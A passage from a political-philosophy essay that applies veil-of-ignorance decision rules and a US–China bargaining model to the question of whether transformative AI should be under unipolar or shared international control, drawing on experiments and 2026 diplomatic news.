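The chance of a decent leader matters far more and is much harder to estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of them will have become authoritarian by 2040. If the risk is spread evenly, each has at least a 6 percent chance of becoming authoritarian (0.25 × 2 ÷ 8). So even if democracies always treated outsiders decently and authoritarian states never did, q would be at most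 about 0.94 for a leader that is a democracy today.

That figure would easily pass the 0.75 threshold and just miss the 0.95 one. But the assumption about democracies is far too generous, since several of these countries ran large empires while holding elections at home. The real figure could be much lower, and it's hard to see what evidence would determine it.

Some of the inputs are value judgments rather than forecasts. Suppose a party thinks that having no say makes an outsider 15 points worse off even under a decent leader, so that the 80 becomes 65. Unipolar control is then worth 18 + 48q, and q has to be above 0.98. The parties couldn't determine from data about AI whether 15 points is the right amount.

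### Is 65 too generous to shared control?

The table gives everyone 65 under shared control unless there is a catastrophe. This assumption is very favourable to shared control, because the table includes both a good and a bad version of unipolar control but no bad version of shared control.

The example is more realistic if 65, the value of life under shared control, is treated as an average. Perhaps life is worth 75 if the controlling body works well and 35 if it is deadlocked, and deadlock has a 25 percent chance. The average is then 0.75 × 75 + 0.25 × 35 = 65. If the chance of deadlock is 50 percent, the average falls to 55, and with equal catastrophe risk the threshold for q falls from 0.75 to 0.59. Each one-point drop in the value of shared control lowers the threshold by about 0.016.

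Deadlock alone doesn't change which option maximin favours, because 35 is still better than 15. But suppose a war between the controlling powers could leave survivors with lives worth only 10. With extinction set aside, the worst outcome would now be under shared control, and maximin would favour the single state. Maximin's support for shared control in this example therefore depends on a worst-case figure that excludes war.

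How likely is a war? Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to worry:

- AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could both believe they would win.
- Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground might be tempted to let AI make nuclear launch decisions.
- A state that is falling behind might attack first, as Goldstein and Salib also fear.
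- Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which is already a possible cause of war.

They also give reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not stop the rival's programme, and both leading powers have nuclear weapons. But the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Rendall and his co-authors think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

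Most of these dangers come from competition between powers, which isn't shared control as defined here. States that must agree on the main decisions have less reason to fear a surprise. However, shared control could break down into competition. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break AI treaties unless threatened with force. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the temptation to cut corners is strongest when two states are nearly level, though states that fear a catastrophe enough may prefer to pause. A party who takes the risk of corner-cutting seriously should give shared control less than 65, and probably a higher risk of catastrophe as well.

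The same argument counts against unipolar control, because a state would first have to gain that control. The 5 percent risk fits a world in which one state is already securely in charge. If the state still has to win a race, rivals may attack it, or it may rush and lose control of its own AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers an American national project that aims at unilateral control. The project would have to stay ahead of other countries while keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and some of its tasks look so difficult that attempting the project might be "unacceptably dangerous".

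If shared control is still worth 65 and carries a 20 percent risk, raising the risk under unipolar control from 5 to 15 percent moves the threshold from 0.59 back up to 0.69. If the parties also lower the value of shared control to 55, the threshold drops to 0.54. So even if sceptics of world councils and sceptics of national projects are both right, the parties would still need better than even odds of a decent leader before they chose unipolar control.

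## Rules between the two, and what people choose in experiments

Under maximin, a one in a thousand chance of a domineering leader is enough to decide the choice, while expected utility weights that outcome by its probability. Several rules fall between these two. With the payoffs already used, and leaving out catastrophe, shared control gives everyone 65. Unipolar control gives insiders 90, and it gives outsiders 80 if the leader is decent and 15 if the leader is domineering. If the leader is 80 percent likely to be decent, the intermediate rules still lead to different choices.

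### Giving the worse cases extra weight

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposes that the parties maximise *risk-weighted expected utility*. They start from the worst outcome, since they are certain to do at least that well. They then add each possible improvement, weighted according to their chance of getting it:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

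Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next worst, and so on, while p₂ is the chance of getting at least u₂. The function r(p) is the weight the party gives to an improvement that has chance p. If r(p) is simply p, the formula gives expected utility. If r is 0 for anything short of certainty, it gives maximin. Buchak uses r(p) = p² as an example between the two, which gives an improvement with an 80 percent chance a weight of 0.64 and one with a 30 percent chance a weight of 0.09.

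With q at 0.8, a party facing unipolar control has a 19.2 percent chance of 15, a 76.8 percent chance of 80 and a 4 percent chance of 90. The chance of getting at least 80 is therefore 80.8 percent, and:

REU = 15 + 0.808² × 65 + 0.04² × 10 ≈ 57.5

The expected utility is about 67.9, so Harsanyi's parties would choose the single state, while Buchak's would choose shared control. Buchak's parties would switch to the single state only if q were above 0.87, compared with 0.75 for expected utility. With a more cautious function, r(p) = p³, the threshold would be 0.91. They would also accept a guarantee only if its failure rate were no more than about 4.9 percent, less than half of what expected utility allows.

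Buchak defends the parties' caution with the example of an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would slightly relieve a pulled muscle and do nothing for a spasm. You might reasonably gamble on heat for your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should use ice on someone else's if you don't know which risks they would take. You should assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Tastes are different, because nobody thinks there is a default flavour of ice cream to buy for a stranger.

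The principle fits the original position well because a trustee behind the veil is choosing for a stranger. Buchak also explains why the parties should not go all the way to maximin. People who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification than those who end up well off, but the well-off are still owed some justification if another choice would have given them far more.

Buchak applies the rule only to distributions in which everyone's outcome is certain, so using it for a leader of uncertain character extends it beyond those cases. This creates a problem, because the figure of 57.5 combines the risk of being an outsider with the risk of having a bad leader. Nebel shows in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that combining these two kinds of risk can lead the parties to an option that everyone would reject. Nebel's example has two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally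 likely states of the world.

| Option | Cat and Dan in state 1 | Cat and Dan in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 10, 20 | 50, 20 |
| F | 46, 10 | 10, 46 |

Nebel's weights for this case are the same as r(p) = p². Cat's and Dan's prospects are each worth 20 under E and 19 under F, so both prefer E. But a party who could be either person in either state faces outcomes of 50, 20, 20 and 10 under E, which score 17.5, and 46, 46, 10 and 10 under F, which score 19. The party therefore chooses F.

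This is awkward for a theory that aims to justify a choice to each person, but it makes little difference to the AI example. Unipolar control scores 56.7 whether a party first works out each person's prospects and then weighs the people against one another, or weighs the people first and the leader's behaviour afterwards. That is still well below 65.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to Buchak's assumption, taken from Harsanyi, that the parties are equally likely to be anyone. To use this assumption, the parties would have to know how many people each arrangement puts in each social class, and Weithman doubts that anyone could know this about principles for a whole society. Buchak has argued that having such information wouldn't make the parties less impartial.

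More fundamentally, Weithman argues that the first principles of justice must express ideals more demanding than impartiality, and that these ideals rule out giving the parties the information. But he allows that Buchak's rule may suit other questions of distribution. Control of AI may be one of them if it belongs in Rawls's constitutional convention, where delegates already know general facts about their society.

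A more practical worry is that caution favours shared control only if it is the safer option, and the example assumes this by treating its value of 65 as certain. Suppose shared control instead has a 75 percent chance of being worth 75 and a 25 percent chance of ending in deadlock, worth 35. The average is still 65, but the risk-weighted value is only 35 + 0.75² × 40, or 57.5. That is almost the same as the value for unipolar control, so the advantage of shared control disappears.

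### When the odds themselves are unclear

Buchak's parties still need a figure for q. Suppose they know only that it lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, which makes unipolar control worth anything from 49.2 to 74.2. One simple rule is to take a weighted average of the two ends, where w is the weight on the pessimistic end:

value = w × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − w) × (highest expected utility)

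Shared control scores higher than unipolar control once w is above about 37 percent. A party with a w above one half is *averse to ambiguity*, meaning that it dislikes not knowing the odds. But a party doesn't need to be averse to ambiguity to prefer shared control, because giving both ends equal weight already puts unipolar control at 61.7, below shared control's 65.

Aversion to ambiguity can change the choice if the range is a little more favourable to the leader. If q lies between 0.6 and 1, unipolar control is worth between 55.4 and 80.4. A party who weights the two ends of that range equally values it at 67.9 and chooses the single state, while one who puts more than about 62 percent of the weight on the pessimistic end chooses shared control.

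A choice between bets on two coins illustrates the dislike of unclear odds. One coin is fair, and you have seen the evidence. The other has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. For all you know, the chance of heads is one half in both cases, yet many people would pay more to bet on the fair coin. Experimenters have found similar preferences among students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives. If these people are reasonable, and a trustee should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude, Buchak's own argument implies that the parties should dislike unclear odds too.

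One version of this view also drops the assumption that chances stop mattering once we know the result. If a hospital has only one kidney and a patient who doesn't get it dies, the standard view holds that it no longer matters whether she had the same chance of getting it as everyone else. A party who thinks it does matter can distinguish a fair contest for control of AI from an arrangement that gives control to one country, which neither maximin nor expected utility can do.

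Suspicion of unclear odds is a sensible habit when someone else may have influenced the evidence and stands to gain from your mistake. For example, a government that wants the final say over AI has every reason to look decent before it gets that power. The habit is sensible even if, as critics usually argue, a fully rational person would settle on a single probability and act on it.

Jabarian (2020), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, challenges a theory by Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve that combines concern for equality with concern about severe uncertainty. He describes a two-stage gamble in which their theory seems to recommend the wrong choice. Nebel's result applies to Buchak's argument and to any other veil argument that rejects the *sure-thing principle*, which says that when comparing two options, we should ignore the cases in which both give the same result. People who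 prefer the known odds in experiments of this kind often violate that principle.

The bigger difficulty for AI is that the odds are unclear for both shared and unipolar control. If the parties know only that the chance of deadlock lies between 20 and 80 percent, shared control is worth between 43 and 67. Unipolar control is worth between 49.2 and 74.2, so it is better whatever weight they give the pessimistic end of the ranges. A party who dislikes ambiguity therefore has to ask whether they know more about how councils behave than about how dominant states behave. Councils and alliances have a long record, but none has governed anything like transformative AI.

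### An average with a floor

The third rule picks the arrangement with the highest average, but only from those that keep everyone above a minimum, F:

maximise average u(a), provided that min u(a) ≥ F

This rule is a version of the mixed conceptions that Rawls found hard to argue against. It is appealing because it protects people from servitude, as maximin does, but still gives weight to improvements above a decent minimum.

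In the example, the choice depends on whether an outsider's life under a domineering leader is above or below the floor. With a floor of 10, every arrangement qualifies, so the parties compare averages and choose unipolar control when q is 0.8. With a floor of 30, they reject unipolar control unless the leader is certain to be decent.

Rawls called principles of this kind "intuitionistic", because people have to balance several values by judgment. Nothing in the rule justifies putting the floor at 30 rather than at 10. Buchak mentions a layered alternative, in which only the needs of people in the lowest occupied layer count. The lowest layer might be people without basic liberties, and the next, people who have liberties but can't meet their basic needs. This makes it easier to say where the floor is, but it also gives any chance of servitude priority over everyone else's poverty.

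A strict floor has the same fault as maximin, since a one in a billion chance of falling below it is enough to exclude an arrangement. The parties could instead accept a small chance of falling below the floor, say 5 percent. Unipolar control without guarantees would still fail at q = 0.8, because a party has a 19.2 percent chance of ending up with 15. If kill switches and similar devices stopped four out of five domineering leaders, that chance would fall to 3.8 percent, and unipolar control with guarantees would qualify.

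The table compares the rules under these assumptions. In the row for unclear odds, q lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and both ends have equal weight.

| Rule | Unipolar control | Unipolar control with guarantees | Shared control | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 67.9 | 68.5 | 65 | Guarantees |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 57.5 | 65.9 | 65 | Guarantees, narrowly |
| Unclear odds | 61.7 | 67.4 | 65 | Guarantees |
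| Average, 5 percent risk of falling below 30 | Excluded | 68.5 | 65 | Guarantees |
| Average, strict floor of 30 | Excluded | Excluded | 65 | Shared control |
| Maximin | 15 | 15 | 65 | Shared control |

Only the two rules that allow no risk of a terrible outcome require shared control. The others permit control by a single state if its guarantees are this strong, though none of the cautious ones permits it without guarantees.

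Stopping four out of five domineering leaders is a demanding condition, given how often states have broken promises to their allies. If the guarantee stopped only half of them, its risk-weighted value would fall to 60 and Buchak's parties would go back to shared control. But for a party who maximises expected utility, the guarantee would be worth 65.3, so they would trust the leader without it.

### What people choose behind a veil

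People in the best-known experiments chose the average with a floor. In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups to agree on a principle for distributing income before anyone knew what their own income would be. The groups could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average while guaranteeing a floor on income, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. Each member then drew an income by lot and received a small payment in proportion to it.

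Rawls had predicted that people in this position would want to make the lowest income as high as possible. The groups reached agreement, as he expected, but they overwhelmingly preferred maximizing average income with a floor. They had to settle how high the floor should be in discussion, because the rule leaves that open. Researchers also ran the experiment in Poland, so the evidence doesn't come only from North America.

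A later American experiment followed a similar plan with 470 people in groups of five at two sites. Participants earned incomes over several rounds and saw how redistribution changed those incomes. When they ranked four principles from 1 to 4, the average with a floor had a mean rank of about 1.6. Before discussion, 58 percent already preferred the principle their group went on to choose.

Other experiments seem to favour Harsanyi. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. Some participants first considered what they would want in a dilemma if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be, and then gave their opinion on the ordinary version. They were more likely than other participants to choose the option that did the most good overall.

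The effect appeared in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars and a real choice between donating to a more or a less effective charity. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the effect came from participants anchoring on their first answer, thinking about probabilities or taking another person's perspective, and found that none of these explained it.

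In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman take the findings as further support for consequentialism, the view that the best choice is the one with the best results. But these dilemmas are a poor test of Rawls against Harsanyi. If one person dies under one option and five under the other, the worst position is death in both cases. Maximin ranks the two options equally, so even a party who cared most about the worst-off could choose to save the five. Control of AI is different because the worst position can be much worse under one arrangement than another.

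Reasoning as if they didn't know their identity did at least make people less selfish. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic who should get a scarce ventilator. Older participants usually opposed favouring younger patients, but came to support it after considering what they would want if they didn't know their own age. The first study had 414 participants, and a replication with 1,276 found the same shift. Again, the result fits more than one rule, since a patient who dies at 25 has had a shorter life than one who dies at 75 and is arguably worse off.

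The experimental evidence closest to this subject tends to support giving priority to the worst-off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant in a tree-harvesting game, where some players had fields full of trees and others had very few. The assistant could either concentrate on the richest fields, which would produce the largest total harvest, or help the worst-off players.

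Participants who didn't know which field they would have were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off. Their attitudes to risk and their politics didn't adequately explain this. They also mentioned fairness more often in their reasons. When they later learned which field they had and had a selfish reason to change their minds, they were more likely than the other participants to keep their original choice.

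That last finding is relevant to Rawls's strains of commitment because it suggests that choosing behind a veil can help people accept the result. But accepting a smaller harvest in a game is much easier than accepting life under a government you can't remove. The game also had no option of maximising the total above a floor, so its results don't contradict Frohlich and Oppenheimer. Given only two choices, someone who wants a floor may well pick the one that protects the people at the bottom.

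People's answers also depend on whether they have a stake in the outcome. In a task about choosing drinks for people with different tastes, maximin best described what participants thought was right. When they learned that they would be among the recipients, they moved towards maximising total satisfaction. Buchak cites a health study in which people counted the interests of the worst-off about five times as heavily as those of the best-off but were far less cautious about risks to their own health. So an experiment in which people gamble with their own money may measure their taste for gambling more than their view of justice. If the parties are trustees, as Rawls imagined, their choices should probably be more cautious than the participants'.

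The sums in these experiments were small, and the worst result was usually a low payment. Someone who accepts a slightly lower income for a higher average hasn't shown that they would accept a 19 percent chance of servitude. The principles determined who got money, medical care or help from an AI, and none gave one group lasting power over another.

None of these veils hid nationality, either. A participant in Ohio could imagine being older, poorer or worse placed in a game without imagining that she was Bolivian. Following the ventilator study's approach, researchers could ask Americans, Chinese, Nigerians and Bolivians who should control transformative AI, then ask again after they had considered the question while imagining that they did not know their own country. If support for control by a single state fell sharply among the American and Chinese participants, that would be good evidence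 that much of it came from national advantage. It would not show whether the cautious answer or the optimistic one was right.

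## Real uncertainty about who will lead

The participants in these experiments had to imagine not knowing who they were. Governments choosing an AI policy have less to imagine, because nobody yet knows who will build the most important systems. Bostrom and colleagues argue that much of the future is therefore already "at least partially hidden behind a veil of ignorance". If they are right, a government might agree to share out of self-interest alone, as insurance against another country taking the lead.

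They admit that this natural veil is uneven, since advanced AI is more likely to come from some places than others. In March 2026, Forethought added a bargaining model that quantifies the gain from an agreement between the two most likely leaders.

### A bargain between two powers

In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Both believe that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage unless they agree to share, and that each has an even chance of winning. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will keep 1.

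Forethought assumes that each power cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so that utility is the base-10 logarithm of the number of units. Going from 10 units to 100 is then as valuable as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The calculation for each side is:

- utility of winning: log₁₀(10,000) = 4
- utility of losing: log₁₀(1) = 0
- expected utility of the gamble: ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2
- certain amount with the same utility: 10² = 100 units

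An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times the smallest guaranteed amount it would accept instead of the gamble. The gamble also yields about 5,000 units on average, so all of the benefit comes from removing the risk of ending up with 1.

The same method works when the odds are uneven. If p is the chance that the United States wins, the gamble has an expected utility of 4p for the United States and 4(1 − p) for China. Half of the resources has a utility of log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.70. The United States will therefore accept an even split if 4p is at most 3.70, so p can be at most about 0.92. China will accept one if its own chance, 1 − p, is at most about 0.92, so p must be at least about 0.08.

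Outside this range the leader wants more than half, though agreement is still possible. If the United States has a 99 percent chance of winning, it will insist on at least 91 percent of the resources, and China will accept little more than one unit.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that utility is logarithmic in resources. If utility were the square root of resources, the gamble at even odds would be worth 2,550 units, and an even split would suit both sides only if p was between about 0.30 and 0.70. If utility rose in a straight line with resources, neither side would gain anything by sharing. The case for a bargain therefore depends on additional power being worth less the more a side already has, and a government that wanted its ideology to prevail everywhere might not accept half the world.

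Forethought also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. If each thought it had a 95 percent chance of winning, each would demand about 63 percent of the resources, and no division could satisfy both. With square-root utility, the same problem would arise if each thought its chance was above about 70 percent. That much optimism on both sides doesn't seem unusual for an arms race.

### Why the gain shrinks

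Forethought measures the gain from a deal by taking all 10,000 units and subtracting the smallest amount that each side would accept instead of the gamble:

gain = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Gain, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 100 | 100 | 98.0 percent |
| 90 percent | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2 percent |
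| 95 percent | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9 percent |
| 99 percent | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8 percent |

Insurance is most valuable when the result is most uncertain. A power that is almost sure to win has little reason to insure against losing, and its rival has little left to offer it.

Forethought argues that waiting shrinks the gain on average, whatever the odds are today, so even a power that is behind has reason not to wait for its luck to change. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, and news over the next year is equally likely to raise this to 95 percent or lower it to 65 percent. The gain is 84 percent of all resources now. Next year it will be either 37 or 96 percent, an average of about 66.

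The leader has a reason to hold out, because its bargaining position improves on average. If the two sides always split the gain equally, the United States would get 5,789 units today, but waiting would be as good for it as a guaranteed 6,503. For China, waiting would be as good as a guaranteed 2,981. Together these are less than the 10,000 units available today, so China could offer the United States 6,700 now and keep 3,300, and both would be better off than if they waited.

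The model treats the odds as outside the two powers' control, but in reality both work hard to change them. If the United States raised its chance of winning from 80 to 90 percent, the least it would accept in a deal would rise from 1,585 units to 3,981. The leading power may therefore want to slow its rival before negotiating, even though this reduces what the two can gain together.

The weaker side has another reason not to wait. Bostrom and colleagues warn that an AI "super-persuader" might be able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal, so a government that negotiated after its rival had such a system couldn't rely on its own consent. They suggest that consent should perhaps count only if the weaker side has a qualified AI adviser of its own.

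### Countries with nothing to stake

Bolivia has practically no chance of a decisive strategic advantage. In Forethought's model, the least it would accept is 10⁰, or 1 unit, which is what it would have anyway. It has much to fear from the outcome, but it can't offer a chance of winning in exchange for protection, so the two powers gain nothing by including it.

The real uncertainty is mostly about which of two countries will lead, and people in the other 191 members of the United Nations can be fairly sure that theirs won't. Total uncertainty would be different. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an extreme reshuffle in which everyone's name goes into an urn and each person draws someone else's position. Poor people would gain from this on average. If AI reshuffled countries in the same way, Bolivia would have as good a chance of leading as the United States, and could trade that chance.

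The parties in the global original position don't know which of these groups they belong to. To see how they would judge a deal between two powers, suppose that each person's utility is the logarithm of the units their country controls, and that every country outside the deal has 1 unit. This invented example extends Forethought's and uses the American and Chinese shares of the world's population, 4.2 and 17 percent.

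- Without a deal, and with even odds, a party has a 10.6 percent chance of living in the winning country. This is as good as a certain 2.7 units.
- If the two powers split everything, a party has a 21.2 percent chance of living in one of them, which is as good as a certain 6 units.
- If the two powers set aside a tenth of the resources for the other 191 countries in equal shares, each of those countries gets about 5 units. A party's prospects are then as good as a certain 22 units.

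The set-aside leaves each power with 4,500 units, still 45 times what the gamble is worth to it. The parties would insist on the set-aside, since it more than triples the value of the deal to them while taking little from the powers. Leaving it out looks even worse under maximin, because the worst position would then stay at 1 unit, the same as with no deal.

Forethought gives a reason to think outsiders would still prefer two dominant powers to one. Two systems can compete and trade, and people can compare them, whereas an autocrat who ruled everything could impose their values and leave no way out. Having two powers might help a Bolivian if either let her in or wanted her country's support. But they might stop competing for anyone's support once they had settled their shares.

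Forethought acknowledges that the veil is partial. It expects agreements to come closer to maximising everyone's welfare when ignorance is more symmetric. By that standard, a veil that hides the future from only two governments is a poor substitute for the original position. Bostrom and colleagues want everyone to benefit, but they argue from fairness to people who bear the risks of AI, which is a moral reason rather than insurance.

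### Making the deal hold

No court can make the United States and China keep a promise to each other. Sanctions and a bad reputation won't deter a state that is about to dominate everyone who might punish it.

Under Forethought's numbers, a power has little reason to cheat if it expects its rival to keep the deal. A power with 5,000 units has a utility of 3.7. Seizing everything would raise this to only 4, while a failed attempt would reduce it to 0, so the power should break the deal only if its chance of success is above about 92 percent. But if it expects its rival to cheat first and leave it with 1 unit, even a poor chance of success makes an attack look attractive. Any system of enforcement therefore has to convince each side that the other isn't about to cheat.

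One possibility is for the two powers to grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations before they become large ones. Forethought thinks this can work if each side can observe the other's capabilities, no single violation is decisive, and both sides care enough about the future. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on satellites and inspections to let each side monitor the other. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, even limited defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. The approach fails if a power can build the decisive technology in secret, and improvements to algorithms are much harder to detect than missile silos.

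The two sides could also make a more modest agreement, perhaps covering only the resources they expect to use within 20 years, and renegotiate it in stages. Forethought cites as a precedent the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But, as with the temporary charter of Forethought's coalition, whoever is stronger at the review can demand better terms. Both powers know this in advance, so they may race to become stronger, and the original agreement may collapse before it expires.

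AI might let states make firmer commitments than they can today. Each power could delegate retaliation to an AI system that would retaliate even when doing so no longer served any purpose. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system applied this idea to nuclear weapons, though Forethought imagines a less crude version, with responses proportional to the offence. A power could also install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal. But China would have to verify what the American system really does, and the US would have to verify China's. A system that retaliates automatically could also retaliate by mistake.

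The two powers could also build an enforcer together, such as an army controlled by AI systems that both had helped design. In the past, any force strong enough to police great powers would have been a prime target for capture. Forethought suggests that jointly designed AI could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to check, but nobody can yet guarantee this for systems this capable. The parties behind the global veil would also worry that an army bound only by a treaty between the United States and China would owe Bolivians nothing, and that Bolivia could not resist it.

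The two powers could also merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy, or develop AI in a joint laboratory. Forethought thinks a mixture of these methods might work and is "more hopeful than not", though it worries that leaders will find the most promising ones too strange to trust. A commenter on its shorter article, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, was less hopeful, because history has many examples of stronger parties breaking their promises once they could. The record of military alliances supports the commenter's view.

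### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

Forethought mainly worries that people would make early deals before they were wise enough. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has no reason to regret it, but someone who gives away a painting without realising it is a Rembrandt has made a mistake. A government could make the same kind of mistake by giving away its claim to resources in space because it can't yet think of a use for them.

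When Russia privatised its economy in the 1990s, the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about shares and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. A poor country that sold its claim on the gains from AI to pay this year's debts might repeat this experience on a larger scale.

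Forethought suggests limiting the damage by capping how much anyone can commit, at perhaps 10 percent of an individual's eventual claim. Courts, or an AI model that both sides had agreed to trust, could also cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people knew when they made them. It would be hard to tell a genuine mistake from disappointment with the outcome, because a power that has just won the race will have a strong incentive to call the treaty a mistake.

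Cullen O'Keefe wrote a legal report on this problem for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He separates three difficulties. People may know all the possible outcomes but not which one will happen, they may not know what the possible outcomes are, and the resulting world may be very unfamiliar to them. A contract can deal with the first difficulty by stating what each side owes under each outcome, but it can't do this for outcomes nobody has thought of.

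O'Keefe's answer is to agree now to be bound by certain decisions that someone will make later, within limits that the parties also set now. Lawyers already have tools for this:

- an option lets one side accept an offer at a later date;
- a deliberately general standard, such as "reasonable", leaves its exact meaning until the circumstances are known;
- a renegotiation clause releases the parties from a duty in certain cases and expects them to agree on a new one;
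- a third party can have the power to settle disputes;
- the law itself releases people from some promises when circumstances change dramatically.

A treaty between the United States and China might, for example, bar either side from gaining a decisive military lead and let a joint panel decide each year what counts as one. This would be much better than a limit on the number of chips, which could become meaningless within a few years.

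The same flexibility can help the stronger side, as O'Keefe recognises. The rule about changed circumstances looks especially dangerous, because the arrival of superintelligence would be such a dramatic change that the winner could use it as an excuse to leave the agreement. It therefore seems wiser to be flexible about how the parties divide resources that nobody understands yet, but rigid about protections whose value is already obvious, such as a ban on attacking other countries.

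### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a new dialogue about AI, but its purpose was not to divide control of the future between them. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both a day later but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The previous exchange was probably the talks that the two sides held shortly before the summit, which China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

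US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. If the two countries do exchange testing methods, each would learn something about how the other measures what its models can do, which could eventually help them verify a larger agreement.

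Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons.

It is hard to tell how significant the new understanding is. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control, and named no military limits. At the end of November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*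 (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

If the two governments take the understanding seriously, it would also rule out some of Forethought's ideas for enforcement, such as an AI system that retaliates by itself or an army under AI control. Bessent says the two presidents rejected both.

There seem to be no reports that the dialogue held a formal session in November, unless the summit counts as one, or that either side has used the incident channel. Meanwhile, the competition has intensified. The US tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies on 16 November, three days before the summit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because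 it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Two governments that accepted Forethought's model and wanted an even split would not behave this way. They may not believe that either will gain a decisive strategic advantage, or each may be too confident of winning. They may also see the appeal of sharing but have no way to enforce it. The available evidence, including the new chip rules, doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

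The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a friendly summit with no major breakthrough. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". But Trump has two years left in office, and an agreement about transformative AI would have to last much longer.

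## What the hypothetical choice asks of a state that leads

An American official could accept every calculation about the parties and still ask what the result has to do with her. She knows that she is American and that her country is ahead, and nobody ever made an agreement behind a veil of ignorance.

### An agreement that nobody made

In *The Original Position*, Dworkin illustrated his objection to hypothetical agreements with two people who discover midway through a hand of poker that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw in the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. Before the game, he would surely have agreed to throw in the hand if this happened, but he isn't bound by an agreement he never made. That he would have agreed only suggests that throwing in the hand is so clearly fair that nobody except the likely winner would object, so the real argument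 for doing it is its fairness.

Sometimes a hypothetical agreement doesn't suggest even that much. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. A government that has just discovered how far ahead it is could make the same argument against a deal to share control that it would have signed five years earlier.

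The argument from the painting example also protects people outside the leading state. If the leader is 90 percent likely to be decent, parties who maximise expected utility may choose unipolar control. The leading state might then tell Bolivians that they would have accepted its rule if they hadn't known their nationality. But if hypothetical consent doesn't bind the leading state, it doesn't bind Bolivians either.

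Dworkin argues that the veil does more than stop people from relying on unfair advantages. It also changes what is in their interests, and so makes them more cautious. If control by one country is obviously unfair, we can rule it out without a veil. If it isn't, we can't justify hiding people's nationality merely as a way to exclude obviously unfair choices.

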